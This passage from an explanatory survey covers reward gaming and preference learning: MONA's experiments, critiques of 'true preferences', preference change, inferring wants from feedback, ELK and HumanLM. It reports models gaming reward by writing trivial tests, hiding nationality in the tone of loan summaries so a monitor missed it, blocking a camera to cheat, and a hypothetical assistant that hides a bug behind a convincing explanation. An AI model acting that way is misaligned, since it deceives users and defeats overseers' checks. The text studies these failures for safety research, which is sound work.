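where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose individual steps make sense to the overseer.

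In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. A second language model scored the tests for correctness, and the program earned reward for passing them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were far too easy. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The version trained with MONA was rewarded in the same way for each step, but it submitted a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training and did better on tests it hadn't written.

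The second experiment had the model summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the summary. In the data, cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary model scored higher because it had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and to infer nationality from the tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged any. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

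In the third, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the data released with the original paper. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Google DeepMind's researchers also started one agent with a policy that always cheated, and training with MONA eliminated the cheating. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

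These results depend on the overseer rating preparatory steps at least slightly lower than normal ones. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests too, since they were correct. Lindner, a co-author of the paper, thought the model scoring the tests probably also favored thorough ones somewhat, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. If it had scored the easy tests just as highly, training would not have favored either kind, and the outcome would have depended on the MONA model's existing habits. The team didn't run that experiment. Lindner argues that early steps in a scheme usually look odd, so an overseer who doesn't understand the scheme will still tend to rate them lower.

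MONA's protection can also disappear if the overseer learns how things turned out. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a separate, fixed model and used the result of its decision as the approval. The summarising model learned to sway that decision through tone, and nationality again affected the outcome. Asking a better predictor can fail in the same way. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward, and an overseer who relied on their forecast would unknowingly reward the trick.

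### What this costs

MONA discourages plans that the overseer can't follow, whether they are good or bad. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. How much performance is lost depends on the overseer. *MONA* proves that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval reflects how well an optimal agent would do, the trained agent acts optimally. The paper nevertheless advised developers in 2025 not to train their current models this way, because they could still detect and correct most reward hacking by other means.

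All of these approvals came from a known good policy or a fixed language model. In a follow-up, Heath tested an overseer that had to learn what to approve of. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, and another how likely it was to be part of cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this poor result to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. If so, the absence of cheating is only weak evidence that the approach prevents it, because the agent also had little chance to learn the overseer's mistakes.

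### A single answer that looks good

An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to win the user's trust now in order to exploit it later, unless the overseer would approve of that first step for its own sake. It still has an incentive to make each action look better than it is. *MONA* acknowledges that the method can't fix sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe. In the programming experiment, models sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Approval alone didn't prevent this, so the researchers discouraged it with a penalty for long programs.

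Lindner told Filan that he worries much more about schemes that take many steps, because they give an AI more ways to fool people and can lead to situations that people don't understand. That is a good reason to prefer short steps, but an overseer's forecast can also be wrong. Filan raised an objection by the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves it because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Training that looks only one step ahead would then reward the first step of a long-term plan that the overseer had misjudged.

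The coding assistant can hide its bug in a single step. An overseer who sees only the finished answer will still prefer the convincing explanation, as in ordinary RLHF, so approval direction adds nothing unless the overseer judges something more revealing than that answer. Showing the overseer the change to the code, with a plain description of what it does, could reverse that preference. But someone would have to make sure the description was accurate, because the assistant would have a reason to slant it.

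Silver and Sutton's proposal suggests waiting to see whether the bug comes back before rating an answer, which conflicts with MONA. Later ratings would catch some bad answers, but they would also make approval depend on outcomes, which is how cheating returned in the loan experiment. Waiting is probably better for an assistant that gives one answer and stops, but an assistant that works on the same program for weeks could use the delay to arrange what the user eventually sees.

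## The view that there is no single true preference to be faithful to

Value learning, assistance games and rewards for felt experience all treat feedback as evidence of a definite true value. In the coding example, they count the user's rating of 0.9 for the hidden bug as inflated because the true value is 0.3. Some critics deny that any fact about the user determines such a number. If they are right, the user has no single true preference for an AI to be faithful to, and reward gaming needs a definition that doesn't refer to one.

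### One brain, several readings

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts, Steiner argues that people are physical systems without a utility function stored inside them. To find out what someone wants, an observer must first choose a model of the person. The observer has to decide, for example, which actions count as mistakes and what to do when the person says different things on different days.

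Steiner gives the example of a person who wants bacon and also wants to stay slim. One observer could conclude that the person really wants the bacon and only likes the idea of being slim, while another could conclude that the person really wants to be slim and buys bacon out of weakness. Both accounts fit what the person buys. A perfect brain scan would show how the craving and the resolution interact, but it wouldn't identify either as what the person wants. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post, concludes more generally that if the exact state of a brain still allows different inferences about what its owner wants, "true values" can't be the foundation for a value learner.

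The argument assumes complete knowledge of the brain, so the remaining disagreement can't be explained by saying that true preferences exist but are hard to discover. Anyone who believes in a single true preference has to say what distinguishes it from the other candidates. Steiner challenges them to explain how their favourite method of detecting values models people, and why that is better than the reasonable alternatives. The challenge is fair, though it doesn't prove that nobody could meet it.

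The dispute affects how a value learner should choose. Dewey's agent assigns probabilities to utility functions as if one of them were correct, then picks the action with the highest average utility. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an averaging agent would serve this meal instead of one that all ten models rate 9. That might be a sensible gamble if one model were true and the agent didn't know which. If all ten are rough descriptions of the same person, the 1,000 is more likely an error in the tenth model.

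### Comparing readings with each other

Steiner keeps Goodhart's law but changes what the proxy is compared with. In the usual version, which Steiner calls Absolute Goodhart, optimisation drives a proxy away from the person's true values. In Relative Goodhart, it drives one reasonable model of the person away from the others. An AI can then go wrong by interpreting people in a way they object to, settling conflicts between interpretations in a way they would reject, or pushing the world into conditions where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

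To avoid this, the AI would have to learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about how others should interpret them. For example, the bacon buyer may want their resolution to count for more than their cravings. The AI should also be reluctant to enter situations where the models of a person diverge. Steiner denies that there is a hidden, wonderful future beyond the reach of ordinary judgement.

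The proposal is circular, as Steiner accepts, because an AI has to interpret people to learn how they want to be interpreted. A reader of the last post raised a more practical difficulty. Sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially when people want AI to invent new technologies, and the AI then cannot stay where the models agree. The posts also leave open how to elicit meta-preferences and use them to change the learning process, so they offer a way to criticise designs for value learning but no finished design.

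### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences are the right kind of target at all. They reject four assumptions that they find throughout alignment research:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility.
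- An AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes either one is better or they tie. Some choices fit neither description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two without finding them equally good. A slightly higher salary abroad would break a tie, but it might not settle this choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. An AI that assigns each option a number anyway has made up a preference for the person.

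Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. In their three-stage model, a person judges the options by separate values, such as honesty or beauty, weighs those judgements against each other where possible, and then decides. The weighing depends on context. People can usually trade quality against cost when they buy groceries, so giving each option a single score does little harm there. A single score is much less suitable for an assistant that helps with the whole of someone's life.

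On this account, RLHF already collects judgments about specific standards rather than preferences. Annotators rate, for example, how well a response follows instructions, which doesn't show what they want overall. The paper proposes making such standards the target. An AI with a narrow task should meet the norms for that task, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on. In the paper's first sketch of that ideal, the assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants and leaves hard choices to them. It may put the person's values ahead of a passing request, and it lets those values change without manipulating the person. It also respects other people and might refuse a request to harm them.

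Such norms help most where people have no definite preference. An assistant advising the would-be emigrant doesn't need to score either country, because its job is to inform the choice. A norm against deceiving users also forbids hiding the bug, even if no one has estimated how much the user values a working program. But feedback can misrepresent whether the assistant followed a norm as easily as it can misrepresent a preference, because an annotator who believes the convincing explanation will report that the assistant did its job well.

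### What is wrong with pursuing a proxy

If people have no single true preference, it is less obvious why pursuing a proxy is a mistake. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when a simple metric replaces a complex value, and argues that the metric distorts the value. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), agrees but doesn't think this makes proxies bad overall, because they also let people act when the real value is too complicated to measure. Neth asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

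The paper describes the world as a list of features. True utility can depend on all of them, but the proxy tracks only some, and limited resources force trade-offs between features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had earlier shown that maximising such a proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications may end up publishing variations of the same paper, because the metric ignores originality.

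This result alone doesn't show the outcome is bad, because the neglected features might not matter much. Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some neglected feature is now above its minimum and every achievable outcome with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. If the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy must leave things worse than they are now.

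In Neth's illustration, the features are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and resources limit them to combinations where

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The proxy counts only happiness, so maximising it leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If true utility is $x + y$ and the world starts with 3 units of each, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If the world starts with 2 units of each, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, and Actual Balance doesn't hold.

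Actual Balance requires only that the present rank above the outcomes in which the neglected feature is at its minimum. This doesn't require a unique true utility function, or even a complete ranking of all outcomes, so Actual Balance can hold on several readings of a person's preferences at once. In the illustration, one reading might give a unit of beauty half the weight of a unit of happiness, and another three times the weight. If the person starts with 3 units of each, the result is a loss on both readings, and on any other that gives beauty at least 42% of the weight of happiness. Critics of true preferences can therefore still say that an AI has harmed someone by pursuing a proxy, as long as the reasonable readings agree on this comparison.

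Neth's argument is about the end of the optimisation process, so it allows that a proxy may improve things for a while. It also creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to maximise something, because a utility function broad enough to capture what people value is usually too complicated to write down, and one simple enough to write down is likely to fail in the way Neth describes.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

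Neth holds values fixed while the world changes. Carroll and colleagues let a person's values change too, in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It extends the standard model of step-by-step decisions and is a tuple $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$ with these parts:

- $S$ is the set of states of the world, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI.
- $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes their preferences, beliefs and moods.
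- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change both.
- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is how the person evaluates a step when they are in cognitive state $\theta$.

Each version of the person can evaluate every step, including those that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the judgement of every version the person could become.

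One of their examples is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. At each step, an AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. The two Dianas evaluate these actions differently:

| Who judges | Doing nothing | Nudging |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

Energised Diana wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired and would rather it didn't. Over three steps, starting with Diana tired, the totals are:

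| Whose judgement counts | Nudge every time | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana's, for all three steps | −300 | 30 |
| Energised Diana's, for all three steps | 300 | −300 |
| Diana's at the time of each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

The apparently fair compromise in the last row depends on putting the scores of two different selves on one scale. Tired Diana could prevent the nudges by raising her objection from −100 to −1,000, and energised Diana could answer by raising her own scores. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end. The compromise, which scores each step by the preferences of the moment, also favours changing the person over a long enough period if the changed person would give sufficiently higher scores on average. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of cases in which a single irreversible change separates two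 sets of preferences.

The conflict remains even if we say that Diana has a single preference that depends on how tired she is. A designer could then make tiredness part of the state of the world and use one reward function, but would still have to decide whether her tired or her energised judgement applies to a nudge that takes her from tired to energised, or the reverse.

### Which self should judge

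The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ mainly in whose judgement they use. The table shows what the AI would do under each objective when Diana starts out tired and the interaction lasts at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | With Diana | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at each moment | Nudges | Rewards making people easier to please |
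| Final | The self at the end | Nudges | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The self at the start | Does nothing | Can lock people into old views |
| Natural shifts | The self that would have existed without the AI | Does nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Does nothing | Often allows only inaction |
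| Myopic | The present self, one step at a time | Does nothing | Misses harm that comes later |
| Privileged | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | The designer must decide which self is right |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible self, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Does nothing | Often allows only inaction |

The final objective is close to ordinary RLHF, in which annotators judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has changed their mind, only the changed view counts. The final objective would favour nudging Diana even if there were only one step. The myopic objective fails with clickbait, which gets a higher reward now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations.

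Carroll and colleagues tried all eight objectives on five small examples and graded the resulting behaviour by their own moral judgement. They judged only the constrained real-time objective acceptable, or roughly so, in all five. Under that objective, the AI left people alone, except in the clickbait example, where it served ordinary news.

A better objective wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Diana's scores and the ways she changes are identical to Bob's in the conspiracy example, so an objective that uses only this information can't nudge her without also nudging him.

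This difficulty remains even when the AI knows exactly how each self would judge, so it is a more serious objection to fidelity targets than the usual complaint that preferences are hard to learn. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, which is enough to show that each objective can fail, but not how often real assistants would face such conflicts.

### Failures on any reasonable reading

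None of this excuses the assistant that hides the bug. The user asked for a repair and wrongly believes they got one. They are worse off whether we judge by what they asked for, what they would think if they knew the facts, or how they will feel when the program fails. Critics of true preferences may reject a value of exactly 0.8 for the repair, but the comparison doesn't require one. If reasonable readings value the repair anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 and the hidden bug anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the repair is better on every reading, even though the hidden bug has the higher expected rating.

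Steiner largely accepts this reply. In most familiar examples of Goodhart's law, people were plainly wrong about what optimising a measure would do, and the idea of true values explains those cases well enough. For example, trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of litter they collect may teach them to tear litter into smaller pieces, which is clearly not what the trainers wanted. The trainers can make cheating harder by inspecting the whole pool before giving the reward, and they don't need a theory of what they ultimately value to do this.

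Reward gaming can be defined without assuming a single true preference. An AI games its feedback when it gets a better signal by doing something that is worse than an available alternative under every reasonable interpretation of what the person wants. The weakness of this definition is that it doesn't say which interpretations are reasonable. For example, the interpretation that users want whatever they rate most highly fits the ratings perfectly and makes gaming impossible by definition. The best reason to exclude it is that users would reject it, since people who learn that an assistant hid a bug don't usually conclude that they wanted it hidden.

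Bob's case also differs from Diana's because it may involve false beliefs. If the theories that win Bob over are false, his later approval rests on a mistake. Carroll and colleagues mention scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct, which could favour the earlier Bob's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise suggest using informed preferences where people change because they learn or reflect. They add that this doesn't settle cases where people change through drift, by deliberately choosing to live differently or by adapting to oppressive conditions. It also doesn't settle Diana's case, since she need not be wrong about any fact, whether tired or energised.

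The distinction between signal and state therefore still applies when an AI benefits from people's mistakes, as with hidden bugs, invented hotel bookings and faked sensor readings. Such cases make up much of what developers now call reward hacking. The distinction gives much less guidance about an AI that changes what someone values without misleading them. A coding assistant that fixes one program may rarely face that problem, but a companion or tutor that talks to the same person for years can hardly avoid it.

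## Whether a person's wants can be recovered from feedback

Even if every user has definite wants that an AI could serve, which critics of true preferences dispute, the AI still has to infer them from ratings, choices and corrections. This feedback depends partly on what the person wants and partly on what they believe, how well they reason and which mistakes they tend to make. A user who gives the code with the hidden bug a high rating might want working code and have been fooled by the explanation, or might want a convincing explanation and have received one, and the AI can't tell which from the rating alone.

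### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone can never determine what they want. It describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

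For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is almost trivial, because one can always choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Three odd accounts therefore fit everything a person does:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and is perfectly irrational.

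If a sensible account $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The mirror image needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The three odd accounts are close to the simplest possible, since they contain little beyond the behaviour itself. A sensible account is probably longer, because it must also record people's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer, but the result about mirror images doesn't depend on it.

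A hand of poker illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want to win money or to charm Bob by letting him win. She can call or fold.

| How Alice judges the hand | If she wants the money | If she wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| By the odds, so she expects to win | Call | Fold |
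| By Bob's confidence, so she expects to lose | Fold | Call |

Suppose Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She could want the money and think the odds favor her, or she could want Bob to win and think, from his manner, that he has the better hand. An assistant that picks the wrong explanation will help her get the opposite of what she wants.

In practice, watching her play when she can see Bob's cards would settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that it assumes she plays sensibly once she knows the cards. Without such an assumption, the mirror-image explanation fits the new hand as well as the old one.

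### Assumptions about how people think

People work out each other's wants all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, and that they didn't get these assumptions from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them would let an AI infer the rest from data.

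Reward models already rely on an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. The Bradley–Terry–Luce formula assumes that people usually pick the option they value more and that their errors are random, which rules out a person who always picks what they value least. But errors that all go the same way get counted as preferences. If convincing explanations fool most users, the reward model is trained as if users valued convincing explanations. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer these together with the person's goals.

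We could also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour. Anyone who reads the programs can tell which Alice wants the money, provided that the variable names mean what they seem to mean, but a brain has no such labels to read.

Normative assumptions work well against the most extreme version of the problem, because they let a designer rule out the possibility that the user is perfectly irrational. They help less when two explanations of the feedback are both sensible, such as that the user is satisfied or that the user has been deceived. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's assessment of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A designer who builds in such judgements has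 to decide whose to use.

### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste. They may also dislike it and want to be healthy, in which case a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which a slight confusion between means and ends produces the worst possible result. An agent moves between three states:

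- The *common state* is worth 0. The agent can stay or try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$.
- The *means* is worth −1. The agent can stay there or go on to the end.
- The *end* is worth a large amount $M$. From there the agent always returns to the common state.

The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

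per step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, this is about 0.97. The worst policy is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the agent's reward function is correct except that it gives the means 5 points instead of −1. Staying at the means then earns 5 per step, while going on to the end earns only about 1.03, because the agent waits about a hundred steps in the common state after each visit. So the agent stays at the means, where the true reward is −1. Any reward above 0.99 for the means has the same effect, even though 0.99 is less than 1% of what the end is worth.

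Standard reward learning can make a far larger error. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to consider where each is heading, but the usual method assumes that they count only the reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, and the data are unlimited, the method learns the long-run value of each state in place of its reward. The formulas that Marklund and colleagues derive in an extended version give these figures for the example, with the common state set to 0:

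| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 |

The means gets nearly as much learned reward as the end because it is one step away from the end. An agent trained on the learned rewards never takes the step from the means to the end.

Something similar happened in 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, which trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. An AI that has learned to value the one-minute exercises might repeat them forever, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more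 reward.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever an agent can rarely return to the end but can easily stay at an unrewarding means. A developer could fix the AI therapist once someone noticed the problem, but it might then settle on another intermediate step.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, offer a more general remedy, which assumes that people judge a clip by the reward so far plus the reward they expect afterwards:

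$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $r$ stands for what the person wants and $V$ for what they expect to follow from the final state. The method learns both from the person's choices. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it goes left. An AI that assumed the person's beliefs were correct would infer that they value something on the left. An AI using the new model can attribute the choice to a mistaken $V$ and still learn that the person wants the treasure.

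Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers the person's goals even when their beliefs are wrong. It also works if people count only the reward within the clip. But it assumes that people add up rewards, and the students in the cold-water experiment apparently didn't. Its results would have to imply that they liked the extra 30 seconds or expected some benefit from them.

### Wants that refer to a person's picture of the world

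The person with the treasure is wrong about where a path leads, but people can also be wrong about what exists. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with only believing that they are. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what the person wants.

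Ghosts are an extreme case, but most human values concern things that people infer from what they see and hear, such as other people, trees and cars. In Wentworth's terms, these values depend on *latent variables*, quantities in a person's model of the world that they don't observe directly. An AI that adopts the person's model will share its mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the things the person cares about may not appear there. The pointers problem is to say what in the world, or in the AI's model, corresponds to each variable in the person's model. "Tree" probably has a counterpart in any good model, because recognising trees helps with prediction.

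Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, formally describes a similar difficulty. An agent updates its picture of the situation with one rule, but the person may use another and attach rewards to the states in their own head. The learner must then discover both the rewards and the states.

Comparisons can mislead an AI about what someone's values refer to. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is happening in a remote country. Most pictures of those worlds don't show it, but a few include news reports of mass graves, and people rank the worlds in those pictures low. The AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

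People asked to rate the AI's actions may not understand what they are rating, which is also a weakness of approval-directed designs. Even a perfectly rational person's choices provide no evidence of how much they value things those choices can't affect, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never influence.

The problem is often mild for everyday requests. A user and a coding assistant can mean much the same thing by "the program works", and tests can check most of it. The problem becomes serious when the AI understands something important that the user has no concept for.

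### Learning what people call good

Even when a person and an AI share a concept, training on labels can teach the AI a different one. Suppose people label 100 outcomes as good or bad and make five mistakes. One hypothesis is that the labels show which outcomes are good, with a 5% error rate. Another is that they show what people will call good, including their mistakes. The first hypothesis gives these labels a probability of only $0.95^{95} \times 0.05^{5}$, so if the second predicts every label, the labels are about 400 million times as probable under the second. A learner that starts with a strong preference for the first hypothesis may keep it for a while, but each further mistake that the second predicts is more evidence against the first.

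The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this confusion in its December 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In its standard example, an AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

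Two different reporters could do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the camera would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

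In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe the main ideas among 197 proposals, with a counterexample to each:

| Proposal | Why it might work | How a bad reporter could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | A human simulator gives the same answer whether or not someone hacked the camera | It picks at random among the possible worlds that fit the camera's view |
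| Penalise sudden changes of answer | A thief can raise a fake screen faster and faster, until it goes up between two frames and the simulator abruptly changes its answer | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | True answers carry useful information | It hides a code in answers that people can't check |
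| Penalise reading much of the predictor's state | The truth may depend on fewer internal facts than the camera image does | In some cases, predicting what people will believe takes fewer facts |

These counterexamples are hypothetical, as nobody had trained a reporter and seen it behave this way. ARC wanted a proposal that was guaranteed to work, and the counterexamples show that none of the proposals meets that standard. ARC awarded 32 prizes, mostly to ideas that failed only under further pessimistic assumptions. It expected that, in practice, a system trained under one of the proposals would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

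### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A human simulator is a problem when it answers questions about the world, but modeling what people believe can help correct their feedback. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball. A system that accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could credit the praise to grasping.

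Their model describes each course of behaviour $\xi$ by features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security flaw. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ be the list of features it really has, $\epsilon(o)$ the features a person believes are present after observing $o$, and $R$ the value they place on each feature. Then

$$\text{true value} = \langle \lambda(\xi), R\rangle \qquad\qquad \text{rating} = \langle \epsilon(o), R\rangle$$

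where the brackets mean that one multiplies each feature by its value and adds the results. Ratings reveal $R$ only for features that people believe they have seen.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reviews several programs and misses the only security flaw among them. The ratings then contain no information about flaws, and a learner could conclude that the evaluator likes them. Adding one program in which the evaluator does notice a flaw solves the problem. With made-up ratings, the two programs might look like this:

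| Program | What it is | What the evaluator believes | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid, with a flaw | Valid | 2 | −3 |
| B | Valid, with a flaw | Valid, with a flaw | −3 | −3 |

The learner infers from program A's rating that a valid program is worth 2, and from B's rating that a flaw reduces that value by 5. It can then lower A's value to −3, even though the evaluator never realises they missed A's flaw.

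In general, the ratings determine the true values if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that people believed they saw. Evaluators can therefore miss a fault in many cases, as long as they notice each kind of fault in at least one. The system also needs accurate information about what they believed when they gave each rating. For the coding assistant, it needs ratings from users who noticed a hidden bug, and the information that the user thought the bug was gone.

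Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so we have to use an approximate model of them. According to Lang and Forré, this model must *cover* the true one. This means that for every set of values the true model allows, the approximate model must allow one that matches it on the true value of every behaviour and the rating of every observation. If the approximate model also leaves no ambiguity, any values it allows that fit the ratings lead to the right conclusions.

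These two requirements are in tension, because a broader model is more likely to cover the truth but may leave more ambiguity. In a small example, a robot hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. A model that allows any reward for pressing can't distinguish a scene from its mirror image, since they look the same from below. The ambiguity disappears if the designers assume that the evaluator values mirror-image scenes equally, which is also a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept.

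For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal representations as the features. Covering then holds if a linear map turns these features into the person's concepts and the model's version of the person's beliefs into their actual beliefs. The first condition assumes a solution to much of the pointers problem, at least for concepts the AI shares with people. To meet the second, developers could prompt the AI to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might have the same blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal and haven't tested it.

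### Simulating a person

Other researchers have trained models to infer the beliefs and goals behind a person's words. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates how particular users would respond to a news story, a blog post or a chatbot. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a simulator for reproducing a user's exact words, so it may learn that someone likes emojis without learning their opinions. HumanLM learns to describe the user's state: their beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and communication style.

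During training, the model writes a description of the user's state, for example that the user feels empathy for the victims of a fire. Another language model, the judge, scores how well the description agrees with what the user wrote. The model also writes full responses, and the judge scores whether they express the same states as the user's real responses. Reinforcement learning raises both scores. At test time, the model reasons about the user's state before it writes a response.

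Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six datasets containing 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, using a different language model as the judge. All versions below except the first are Qwen3-8b with further training.

| Simulator | Average agreement with real responses |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b without further training | 9.5% |
| Trained to imitate the wording | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the response score only, with reasoning | 10.4% |
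| HumanLM | 13.2% |

HumanLM's relative improvement over the best alternative on each dataset averaged 16.3%. Training the model to imitate users' wording made it worse than not training it, and its responses often took the opposite side from the real user. In another test, 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with responses from three simulators. They judged HumanLM's response the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, versus 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two.

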